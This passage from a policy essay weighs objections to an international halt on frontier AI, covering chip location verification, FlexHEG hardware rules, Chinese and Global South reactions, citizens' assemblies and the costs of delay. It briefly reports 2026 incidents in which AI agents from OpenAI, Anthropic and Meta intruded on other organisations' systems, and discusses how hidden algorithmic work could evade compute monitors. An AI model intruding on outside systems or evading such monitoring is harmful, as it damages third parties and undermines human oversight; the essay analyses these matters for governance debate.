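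The first of these answers is less comforting than the second for advocates of a long halt. If voters would end a halt rather than accept the surveillance it required, the surveillance would be less dangerous, but the halt would also be less likely to last.

The economist Robin Hanson is one of the critics who object to a halt without addressing the privacy-preserving designs. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, he argued that a pause would gain little, because the number of nations, firms and organisations able to make, buy or rent powerful AI was rising fast and nothing suggested that a breakthrough in controlling AI was near. When a reader asked about the stakes, he estimated a low chance that AI would soon kill all humans, and said he would place a high value on a successful AI civilisation even without them. Another reader complained that pause advocates openly acknowledge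 the difficulties he had raised, and Hanson answered that reading and citing everything they had written was too much to ask.

### MIRI's answer and the underlying disagreement

Scher and colleagues concede that parts of MIRI's plan lend themselves to authoritarian abuse, but they defend the plan by comparing that danger with losing control of a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the wider campaign from MIRI, make the comparison more bluntly on a page of their book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*. They defend a limit on private ownership that nine H100s, worth at least $270,000, would exceed. They argue that "everyone dies" if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects.

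The page also concedes that building AI will not always take enormous computing power. Even if governments banned new language models and huge data centres, people could study the existing models, learn something about how intelligence works and invent more efficient algorithms that monitors would miss. Critics who fear that monitoring will keep expanding can read this as confirmation.

Much of the quarrel comes down to a comparison of two risks. Suppose that a halt lowers the chance of extinction by *a* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *b*, and that somebody considers tyranny *t* times as bad as extinction. On those two counts alone, the halt is worth having if

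*a* > *t* × *b*

Belrose treats permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so *t*, the badness of tyranny relative to extinction, is close to 1. The export-control adviser thought tyranny could be worse than extinction, which would put *t* above 1. With *t* at 1, a person should accept a halt that they think would cut the chance of extinction by 20 percentage points and add 5 points to the chance of tyranny, but refuse one that they think would cut the chance of extinction by only 1 point and add 2 points to the chance of tyranny.

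Private verification can lower only the part of *b* that comes from reading other people's data. If that part is half a point of the second person's 2 points, perfect privacy leaves 1.5, and that person still says no. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why better hardware has changed so few minds. To win over critics like Belrose or Barnett, advocates would have to lower the risk from the institution that gives the orders, or convince them that AI is more dangerous than they think.

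### Nvidia, Washington and chips that report their location

People outside these debates have also judged hardware that reports on its owner. In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the House version, from a bipartisan group of eight members, would require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them. The bill is unrelated to a halt, but a register of chips would need the same function. A location check also reveals much less than any method for checking what a chip computes.

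Nvidia, which would have had to build the function, said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the bill replied in the fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* that they wanted none of these either, citing a clause that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. Their preferred method sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Companies, not the government, would have to show that their chips were still in authorised places, and data centres cut off from the internet could rely on periodic visits. The supporters add that Nvidia agrees it could provide location checks in software. The company's resistance was therefore more about what a government might do with the method, or what customers might suspect, than about whether it works.

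Luke O'Grady's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, makes the technical case against the bill. American and allied governments, armies and hospitals buy the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who broke the location function could learn where their most sensitive computers were, and might use it to get in and disable them. O'Grady also notes that the Senate version directed officials to study ways of modifying the functions of smuggled chips. This is consistent with the clause the supporters quote, since a government can study a kill switch without requiring one, but it helps explain why the clause reassured so few opponents.

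O'Grady cites the Clipper chip of 1993 as a precedent. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt calls and data while leaving government a way to read them. Officials repeatedly promised that it was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the feature that gave government access. Only one commercial telephone ever used the chip, and political support collapsed. The comparison fits some designs better than others. The Clipper chip let officials read what people said, which a timed signal does not. FlexHEG is supposed to be open for anyone to examine, so researchers could look for such a flaw before the chips went on sale. But a processor that needs approval to keep running would be a much more valuable target for attackers than a chip that only answers a signal.

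Another opponent, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, argues that a chip's location means little without context. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer wants officials to vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud computing more closely, and to track "value, behavior, and intent". This may catch more smugglers, but it collects far more information about people than a timed signal does, so rejecting the hardware can lead to surveillance that is worse for privacy.

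Neither O'Grady nor Hoefer writes for a digital-rights group, and both worry more about hackers than about inspectors. O'Grady's organisation has, however, long opposed government access to encrypted messages, including under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act. It is unclear what the main digital-rights groups think of using such hardware to verify a halt.

### How China received the idea

China reacted to the bill before Congress had passed anything. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoors. In mid-August, *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, warned of consequences for supply chains and digital security, and said that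 trackers had reportedly been found in some American exports. Press reports that month described devices hidden in shipments of servers. These are different from a function built into a chip, but a customer who has found a tracker in a shipment may still suspect that the chips contain one.

Some of this was tactical, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and gains when they distrust American ones. The motive hardly matters for a treaty, because Chinese operators would have to run the monitoring hardware and Chinese officials would have to believe its reports about American data centres.

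American commentators expected buyers elsewhere to react the same way. DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published in India as a House committee prepared to consider the bill, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are. It objects to the government mandating such checks, because a mandate would give the impression that American control was deepening and raise doubts about the privacy and reliability of American technology.

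These reactions are evidence about trackers that one country imposes on another. A halt would require both countries to accept inspection, and the Oxford Martin design would let them build the monitoring devices together because neither trusts the other's chips. The 2025 quarrel shows why joint construction is necessary, but it leaves open whether Beijing would trust a jointly built device, because nobody had offered it one.

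The critics of surveillance and traceable hardware can be sorted as follows:

| Critic | Verdict | What the critic would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter of 2023 | Rejects the private design as unproven and unlikely to be chosen | Unclear, though concedes that control may prove necessary |
| Former export-control adviser | Rejects, after looking for a private mechanism | Some export controls and checks on customers |
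| Belrose | Rejects global enforcement without discussing private designs | No worldwide pause |
| Barnett | Accepts with conditions | Rules that stop dangerous AI, if anyone can write them; perhaps a brief pause |
| Hanson | Objects to a pause without taking up the designs | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Rejects backdoors and kill switches | Apparently, location checks in software |
| Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Rejects mandatory location checks | Export policy that adds no weakness to chips |
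| Hoefer | Rejects location checks | Closer vetting of buyers and cloud customers |
| DQI | Accepts with conditions | Location checks that companies choose for themselves |

### China's response to the slowdown calls

The exclusion objection became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026. In his first essay, Amodei asked the world to slow down and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

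Chinese analysts made several complaints. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, told the paper that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing research institute, accused the leading companies of turning a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Zhang also noted that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion on the stock market.

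Some Americans agreed about the motive. The same article quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI official, as calling the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself.

Liu Dian of Fudan University explained how safety rules could have this effect without anyone intending it. Testing and audits cost a leading company little relative to its size but can cripple a newcomer. If compliance costs $50 million a year, for example, it takes 0.5 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $500 million one. An international fund could pay such costs for small developers, and MIRI's draft would cover part of poorer countries' costs. Such funding would answer Liu's complaint but not Zhang's, because companies that can afford to follow the rules may still have had no part in writing them.

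Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that anybody would slow down. Ma said in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". This prediction was at least partly wrong. By the end of November Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its own work "at a real competitive cost". But the delays are small, and the companies measured and announced them themselves, so Ma could still say that the race goes on.

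Some of these complaints would not apply to a halt on MIRI's terms. It would stop American companies from the first day, whereas Amodei's plan lets them continue at a slower pace. China would also sit on the Executive Council and could veto its decisions. The American lead that a halt would freeze may also be smaller than the word "hegemony" suggests, since Qi cites a Stanford report that found a performance gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models.

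Other complaints would remain or grow. The United States and its allies would keep their advantage in making chips. A company that has nearly caught up may also resent a freeze more than a company that is far behind, because it expects to take the lead soon. China's strategy of giving models away would suffer too. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Global Times, and developers had built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using all of these models, but Chinese companies could not release stronger ones.

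Some of the Chinese response favored coordination. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" because they obstruct global governance of AI. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told Qi that no country could handle the problem alone and that the major economies had to coordinate. Experts quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argued that the winner of a race could not escape its risks. Global Times chooses whom it quotes, and these remarks fit Beijing's official line, so they are better evidence of what the government wants said than of what Chinese researchers believe.

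### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese AI scientists gave a fuller answer on 2 December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong organised by universities in Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report of the discussion. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee for AI, said, "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that China should not hinder development "simply because of one concern or another".

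Gao thought governments might restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, which are roughly the systems that worry advocates of a halt. Headlines such as International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) nonetheless presented his position as a flat refusal. His position partly resembles Aguirre's proposal to stop only the most dangerous capabilities, and it counts as conditional acceptance of some limit, though not of MIRI's.

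But Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the session, warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. MIRI gives a similar reason for capping computing operations instead of capabilities. If Xue is right, a rule like Gao's could take effect only after somebody had built the system it was meant to prevent.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to who was setting the pace. He said evidence and market forces should decide it, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. Such reporting would be a form of verification, but it would cover events only after they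 happened and would need no inspectors in data centres.

Xinhua's own report on the forum omitted the argument over slowing down. It quoted Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, as saying that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, and that broad principles now needed to become laws and clear responsibilities.

Chinese views were also less settled than these remarks suggest. In mid-November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest such language yet in a Chinese publication of that authority, but the Qiushi article did not call for a slowdown. A few days later, Trump said that he and Xi had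 agreed on "some joint guardrails". The Chinese record of their meeting gives little detail. The Chinese company Zhipu, meanwhile, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what both Amodei and Aguirre most want to restrain.

Throughout their remarks, these speakers demand an end to export controls and an equal part in setting the rules. None of them was responding to an offer of shared computing or money. A development fund would not satisfy their demand, and China is in any case more likely to pay into one than to draw on it.

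### Africa, India and Latin America

China's views are a poor guide to those of other developing countries, because China has frontier companies and would be one of the two governments in charge under MIRI's draft. A Kenyan ministry, for example, would face Chinese inspectors as well as American ones. Officials from Africa, India and Latin America have made their demands mostly in discussions of AI in general, so any account of how they would respond to a halt is partly inference.

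At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. In April, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July the leaders of the BRICS group, meeting in Brazil, called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, so that developing countries would take part. These are requests for three separate things, and the replies described so far do not meet them equally well:

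| Demand | Example | Reply on offer | What the reply leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The Kigali proposal for a fund | Development funds, a share of profits | Nobody is obliged to pay, and a halt may shrink the profits |
| Access | Modi's speech in Paris | Shared computing, approved models, open weights | Access to foreign systems can end, and building stronger ones is forbidden |
| A vote | The BRICS statement | Advisory conferences, possible later seats on a council | The United States and China decide first and can keep others out |

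A government may care about one of these far more than the others. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that many developing countries are too indebted for costly industrial policies on AI, but can still benefit by adopting the technology and creating conditions in which businesses use it well. Such a country would lose little in the near term from a ban on training large models, and would gain a good deal from cheap, dependable access to existing ones. It might accept a halt on terms that India or Brazil would refuse.

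Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are much more doubtful that sharing is an answer. Both work on AI governance, Wiaterek at the Centre for AI Security and Access, which she co-founded. They say that Global Majority countries, their term for those usually called developing, want control over AI and sovereignty as AI economies. They argue that "sharing" can mirror dependency, since the giver decides what to give, and that the word "benefits" can hide how far the profits depended on taking resources from poorer countries.

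Wiaterek and Snoeij cite discouraging precedents for benefit-sharing. Several agreements promise countries benefits when foreign scientists use their genetic resources, including samples that lead to vaccines and other pandemic products, but the countries usually don't receive them. The United Nations declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, yet most countries still depend on the major powers for space technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI to follow the same pattern if nothing changes. They think the United States and China would use shared AI to win allies, as both already do with foreign aid, and that each recipient would have to choose a side.

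A halt run jointly by the two powers might relieve the pressure on other countries to choose between them, because neither power would be racing the other for influence through better models. But those countries could also no longer bargain for better terms by threatening to buy from the other side, since both suppliers would enforce the same rules.

Wiaterek and Snoeij would accept benefit-sharing arrangements that leave recipients less dependent on Washington or Beijing. Their main candidate for a government with enough bargaining power to demand such arrangements is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. They suggest that India could use that position to ask for both frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. During a halt, a fund or shared agency could offer India the systems, but it could help India develop its own above the training limits only if the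 United States and China both approved an exemption.

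## Objections that would remain if every reply worked

Suppose that engineers solve every technical problem, so that chip attestations are accurate, nobody can break into an enclave, and inspectors learn only that a training run stayed under the limit. Suppose also that the international agency follows its own rules and that rich countries pay into the development fund in full and on time. Better hardware and more money could not resolve any objection that a critic still had under these conditions.

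### Who sets the limit

Even perfect hardware only enforces a limit that somebody has chosen. Officials cannot measure how many FLOP make a model dangerous, so somebody has to set the limit by judgement and keep revising it. The MIRI draft leaves much to that judgement. Scher and colleagues let the scope of "dangerous AI activities" change as the agreement operates, and admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and should more clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. The 30-day emergency power over the research ban also covers the training thresholds and the cluster limit. The technical body could pause a whole class of training runs that showed worrying behaviour.

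Each of these powers has a sensible safety purpose. Together they mean a company or government could not tell from the treaty what it would be allowed to build next year. The officials who decide this would gain influence as people came to rely more on AI.

Advocates can answer that governments routinely license dangerous technologies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, points out that American regulators can ground a plane or refuse a drug without making planes or drugs. A body that can only approve or block a technology has much less power than one that owns it. Carlsmith finds this fairly reassuring within one country but much less so between rival countries. To approve a new system, an international body would have to study the developer's safety case, which might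 contain its most valuable algorithms. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, the US government would assume that the Chinese government had seen the algorithms.

Perfect private testing would help, because a program could run the agreed tests without showing anyone the model. But somebody would still have to decide whether passing was enough, and to judge that they would probably need to understand how the model worked. The two powers could avoid the secrecy problem by pooling their research, but then the body that gives permission would come close to running the only project.

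A flat ban avoids most of this because it leaves little to decide, but it also rules out exemptions for medicine, and somebody still has to choose when to end it. The objection therefore remains. People have to set the limit, even if good procedures can make them answerable to others.

### A citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants the public to take part in the decision. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares slowing AI to a stag hunt. All the hunters would rather share a stag, but each will settle for a hare if the others seem about to leave. They need assurance, which Landemore and Tang think takes both verification and a witness all sides believe. If the companies choose the evaluators and the thresholds, the evaluations could not reassure a rival government. Landemore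 and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described a process in three stages:

1. Chatbots that already reach hundreds of millions of people would ask them what they want AI to do, what it must never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft within months, with the results broken down by region.
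2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

Parts of this have worked on a small scale. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about harassment in virtual reality, and in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned almost 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude in a week. But both were the companies' own projects. Landemore concedes that a document drafted by AI from an unrepresentative sample would have limited legitimacy. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society on Earth.

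An assembly is also better at some questions than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility, but usually lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical incident, and that giving them the details could be dangerous. An assembly could reasonably decide which exemptions deserve priority or what evidence would justify ending a halt. It could not work out whether 10²⁴ FLOP was the right threshold, or meet quickly enough to change it after a sudden breakthrough. It could address emergencies only by setting bounds in advance, such as how long an emergency limit may last.

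The present pace of development has no obvious public mandate either. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that in five national polls between 55 and 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But wanting slower AI does not imply accepting Chinese inspectors. An assembly might not win over people who distrust the agency, either. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, argues that such bodies do not restore trust.

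Landemore's process would have a better claim to represent the people living under a halt than an Executive Council of two governments would. But its conclusions would not be legally binding. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which still has influence. Countries that refused to take part might lose preferential access to chips, a penalty that chip-making states would presumably impose. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, has the more modest aim of making community assemblies and citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

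### Turning the machinery to other uses

In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN inspections for banned weapons in Iraq as cover for spying on the Iraqi government, as American officials acknowledged in 1999. Better instruments for the inspectors would not have prevented this.

Chips that enforce rules would be even more tempting to misuse, because their rules are meant to be adaptable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a system in which states vote on the rules for FlexHEG devices. A majority could pass a rule that throttled a type of chip or model used mainly by a single rival, and hardware that worked perfectly would enforce it.

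One remedy is a mutual veto, under which chips accept new rules only if every major power has signed them. This protects the signatories from one another, but it would not protect India if the United States and China agreed that neither wanted an Indian competitor. Giving smaller states a shared signature would help, but each extra signatory makes the system slower to tighten, because the government least worried about AI can block a new restriction.

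Voting has a different weakness. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, opponents must hold

*n* − *k* + 1

votes to stop it. With nine votes and a requirement of six, that is four. A great power with one vote would be exposed, so it would demand enough votes to block changes alone, which brings back the veto. Even a veto may not last. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change how the chip accepts later updates, so a government under pressure in a crisis might sign away its protection for good.

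If signatories deadlock, an expiry date can end either the controls on computing or the computing itself. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers unless its members renew them. FlexHEG chips would instead lock when their rules expired, so any signatory could demand concessions from the others by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the designers would let a majority extend the old rules. A sunset clause protects better against abuse, but it would be risky for a halt that had to last, since one government could end it by refusing to renew.

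Hardware with fixed functions looks more promising. A device that only reports what a chip is doing gives nobody a new way to turn the chip off, and the owner can see each request and refuse it. During a halt, though, refusing could lead to sanctions. The designers also suggest guarantees that no later rule could remove, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run anything, and large ones could always run certain approved models.

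Rules could also be designed so that they can be loosened but never tightened, which would stop governments from adding new demands after the chips were in use. But then nobody could lower a training threshold as algorithms improved, or force owners to install a security fix. A halt can safely include this protection only if its limits on research are almost completely effective.

These remedies all concern chips, but enforcement would also create lists of researchers, interview records and networks of informants. Hardware cannot restrict what officials do with that information. Leicht's *Locked Down* recommends dividing security powers over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. This is ordinary constitutional advice, and it works best in countries that already follow it. Reporting-only hardware and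 a guaranteed baseline would remove most of the danger from the chips, but the files on people would remain as open to abuse as any other government records.

### Dependence without interference

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes interference, where somebody actually blocks, threatens or punishes a person, from domination, where somebody could do so at will, even if they never do. One of his examples is a slave with a kindly master, who may never be punished but always has to keep the master's goodwill.

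Even a fully paid development fund would leave its recipients dependent on a government that can cut off their access. Suppose the fund pays for doctors in Dhaka to use an American model every day, and the service is never interrupted. Bangladeshi ministers still know that the US government could order the company to end that service. They may hesitate to vote against the United States at the UN, and an outside observer would see no interference.

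Advocates' best answer is to make the gift irreversible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a state could place a model on other countries' secured chips in a way it could not later undo. Recipients could use the model in complete privacy, but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards. If the chips' baseline rules also allowed approved models to run indefinitely, the giver could not withdraw existing access for as long as the chips lasted. This would be much better than any promise of continued funding.

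It does much less for a country that wants to build its own systems, because any exemption from the training limits would still need others' consent. For Pettit, a law can restrict people without dominating them if they share control of it and can effectively contest it. By this standard, a smaller fund with a vote and an independent court would be better than a larger one without them. The MIRI draft gives most members neither a vote nor an independent court. Most countries already depend on a few foreign companies for AI, but a halt would make it harder for them to play one supplier off against another.

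### A frozen lead

Even if every country shared the best existing models, the countries with the most chips would stay ahead. Suppose two countries run the same model, one on 5 million H100s and the other on 50,000. The first can run 100 times as many copies and use them for research, cyberattacks or office work. To close this gap, an agreement would have to redistribute chips as well as models.

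Defenders of a halt can reply that the gap between leading and trailing states would otherwise grow. A country with better AI can use it to develop still better AI, and those behind may be unable to catch up. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, leading states would much rather promise not to threaten anyone's security and keep developing AI. Trailing states may prefer an agreement that preserves the current balance of power, and should ask for one while they still have military and economic leverage. A halt is closer to what trailing states want.

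This is a good answer for a country that had no chance of catching up. Niger, for example, probably loses less from a fixed gap than from a widening one. The answer is weaker for a country a year or two behind, or for one that expected more efficient algorithms to bring frontier models within its budget.

Carlsmith has the opposite worry, that democracies could lose their lead if restraint gives authoritarian states time to catch up or access to secrets. Perfect verification would largely remove that danger by keeping every country more firmly in its current position, which is what the excluded countries object to.

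### The price of waiting

A halt also postpones whatever good the forbidden systems would have done. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of what this means for people alive today. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence built now would kill everyone, Δ the amount by which a year's wait would lower that chance, and *d* a person's chance of dying of something else during the year. If a safe superintelligence would put an end to ordinary death, waiting improves the person's prospects when

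(1 − *d*) × (1 − *p* + Δ) > 1 − *p*

Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent for *d*, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If *p* is 20 percent, the year's wait has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent for *d*, which raises the requirement to about 2 points, and concludes that people alive today should want a delay of a few years at most.

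Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high and that future generations should count too. For civilisation as a whole, the relevant danger during a halt is that some other catastrophe destroys it, which he puts at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Safety research early in a halt could easily reduce the risk from AI by more than that, but later years might achieve less while dangers such as engineered pandemics grew. He therefore criticises advocates who would accept a halt even if the risk from AI were 1 percent or less, or who demand something close to proof before lifting it. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

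People differ widely around these averages. Somebody with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year would need the wait to cut the risk by about 4 points. Many of the people with the most to gain from quick medical progress live in countries with few doctors. If better AI would have raised a poor country's growth by one percentage point a year, a decade without it would also leave incomes almost a tenth lower.

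Advocates have several partial answers. Existing models could keep spreading to countries that have barely begun to use them. The MIRI draft's exemption for medical technology could cover even training runs above the ban's threshold. Aguirre hopes that tools without much autonomy could deliver many of the benefits people want from more general systems, though Carlsmith expects larger sacrifices than Aguirre does.

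The fund may be the best answer at first. Many poor people die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat, so money for clinics and vaccines could save more of them than a better chatbot would. That argument gets weaker the longer a halt lasts, because money cannot buy a cure that nobody has discovered. The poor could be better off during a short halt with a generous fund, but if the halt lasted decades, some people would die who might otherwise have lived, and the fund could not compensate them.

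### Critics who reject the premise

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They reject the idea that governments should prepare for a sudden superintelligence. They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents (resilience) than limit who can build powerful systems (non-proliferation). In their view, non-proliferation concentrates power and leaves everyone badly prepared if a restricted system escapes control. Perfect verification chips would make the limits easier to enforce, and so would concentrate power further.

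In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) made a similar case for openness, warning that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power unsustainably. He argued that defending society has to be balanced against empowering society to defend itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get a head start. For instance, AI might be able to break into critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all.

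The disagreement is largely about facts. Hendrix describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. An AI attack on a computer network does not depend on the victim adopting AI, so it need not take years even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals and courts will take that long to absorb the technology. A halt could also give defenders time to prepare, so people who favour resilience need not oppose every limit on development. But they would have good reason to oppose one that kept the best defensive tools from most defenders.

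Critics in AI ethics object that calls for a halt neglect the harm AI companies are already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made this argument in 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They cited exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, and synthetic media. A halt would leave all the systems responsible in use. Governments could regulate them at the same time, but they have limited attention, and a global inspection regime would take up a lot of it.

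A fully paid fund might even make matters worse by bringing these companies millions of new customers. The fund could instead require companies to pay data workers decently and obtain data lawfully, but none of the main proposals for sharing AI makes this a central condition. The complaint is a good reason not to treat a halt as a complete policy on AI, but it is not a good reason to reject one if the danger of extinction is real.

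### Whether unrestrained development would be worse

The three replies do most for the objections about dependence and delay, and nothing for critics who reject the premise:

| Objection | Reply that touches it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sets and revises the limit | An agency with shared decisions | The discretion of whoever controls the agency |
| Others can reuse the machinery | Hardware that only reports | Files on people, and pressure on owners who refuse to report |
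| Benefits create dependence | Models that the giver cannot withdraw | The need for permission to build, and for new chips |
| The leaders stay ahead | Shared models and computing power | Differences in chips and skills, and no chance to catch up |
| Delay costs lives and growth | A fund, existing models, medical exemptions | Benefits that only stronger systems could bring |
| The premise is wrong | None | Doubt that a halt is necessary, and harm from existing AI |

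Advocates also argue, mainly in response to the fear of concentrated power, that development without a halt would concentrate power even more. Carlsmith takes this seriously. A company or government that led in AI could become extremely powerful, and a slowdown might give democracies time to build checks against that. Even governments that doubt AI could escape control might join a halt to keep a rival from gaining military supremacy.

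On this argument, the risk of tyranny under a halt should be compared with the risk under unrestrained development. If, to use invented numbers, a halt carried an 8 percent chance of permanent tyranny and unrestrained development carried a 6 percent chance, the halt would add only 2 percentage points of risk. If unrestrained development carried a 10 percent chance, the halt would reduce the risk. Carlsmith gives no numbers of his own. He leaves open whether restraint would make power more or less concentrated overall, and considers this one of his main worries. He is most concerned about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI-powered military dominance to enforce the limits.

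How much force a halt would need depends partly on what governments believe. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A government that believed this could well hold back as long as its rival did too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts the same idea into a formula. Let *W* be the value of winning the race compared with keeping the present balance, *c* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *f* the chance that the first to cheat wins. Cheating doesn't pay if

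*W* × (1 − *c*) × *f* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times the present balance and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as a cheat's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth twice the present balance, that chance must be below about 56 percent. Good verification lowers it by exposing cheats early. Governments that shared the fear of catastrophe might therefore need little more than assurance. Those that did not would have to be bribed or coerced, and coercion carries the greatest danger of concentrated power.

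The case for a halt also depends on what the alternative is. MIRI compares a halt with a superintelligence controlled by a few people, but many critics would choose neither. Strict national licensing is another option. Carlsmith is more hopeful about it than about international control, though he doubts it could go very far while other countries kept racing. A halt has to be better than the best course governments might realistically take instead.

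The length of the halt also matters. Carlsmith thinks that controls on compute could hold off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research. Over decades, governments would also have to find secret work on algorithms. He writes that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that there was none would be "extremely scary in itself", even if AI helped to protect privacy. The comparative defence is therefore fairly strong for a halt of a few years among governments that fear the same catastrophe, but much weaker for the decades-long halt that MIRI wants to make possible.
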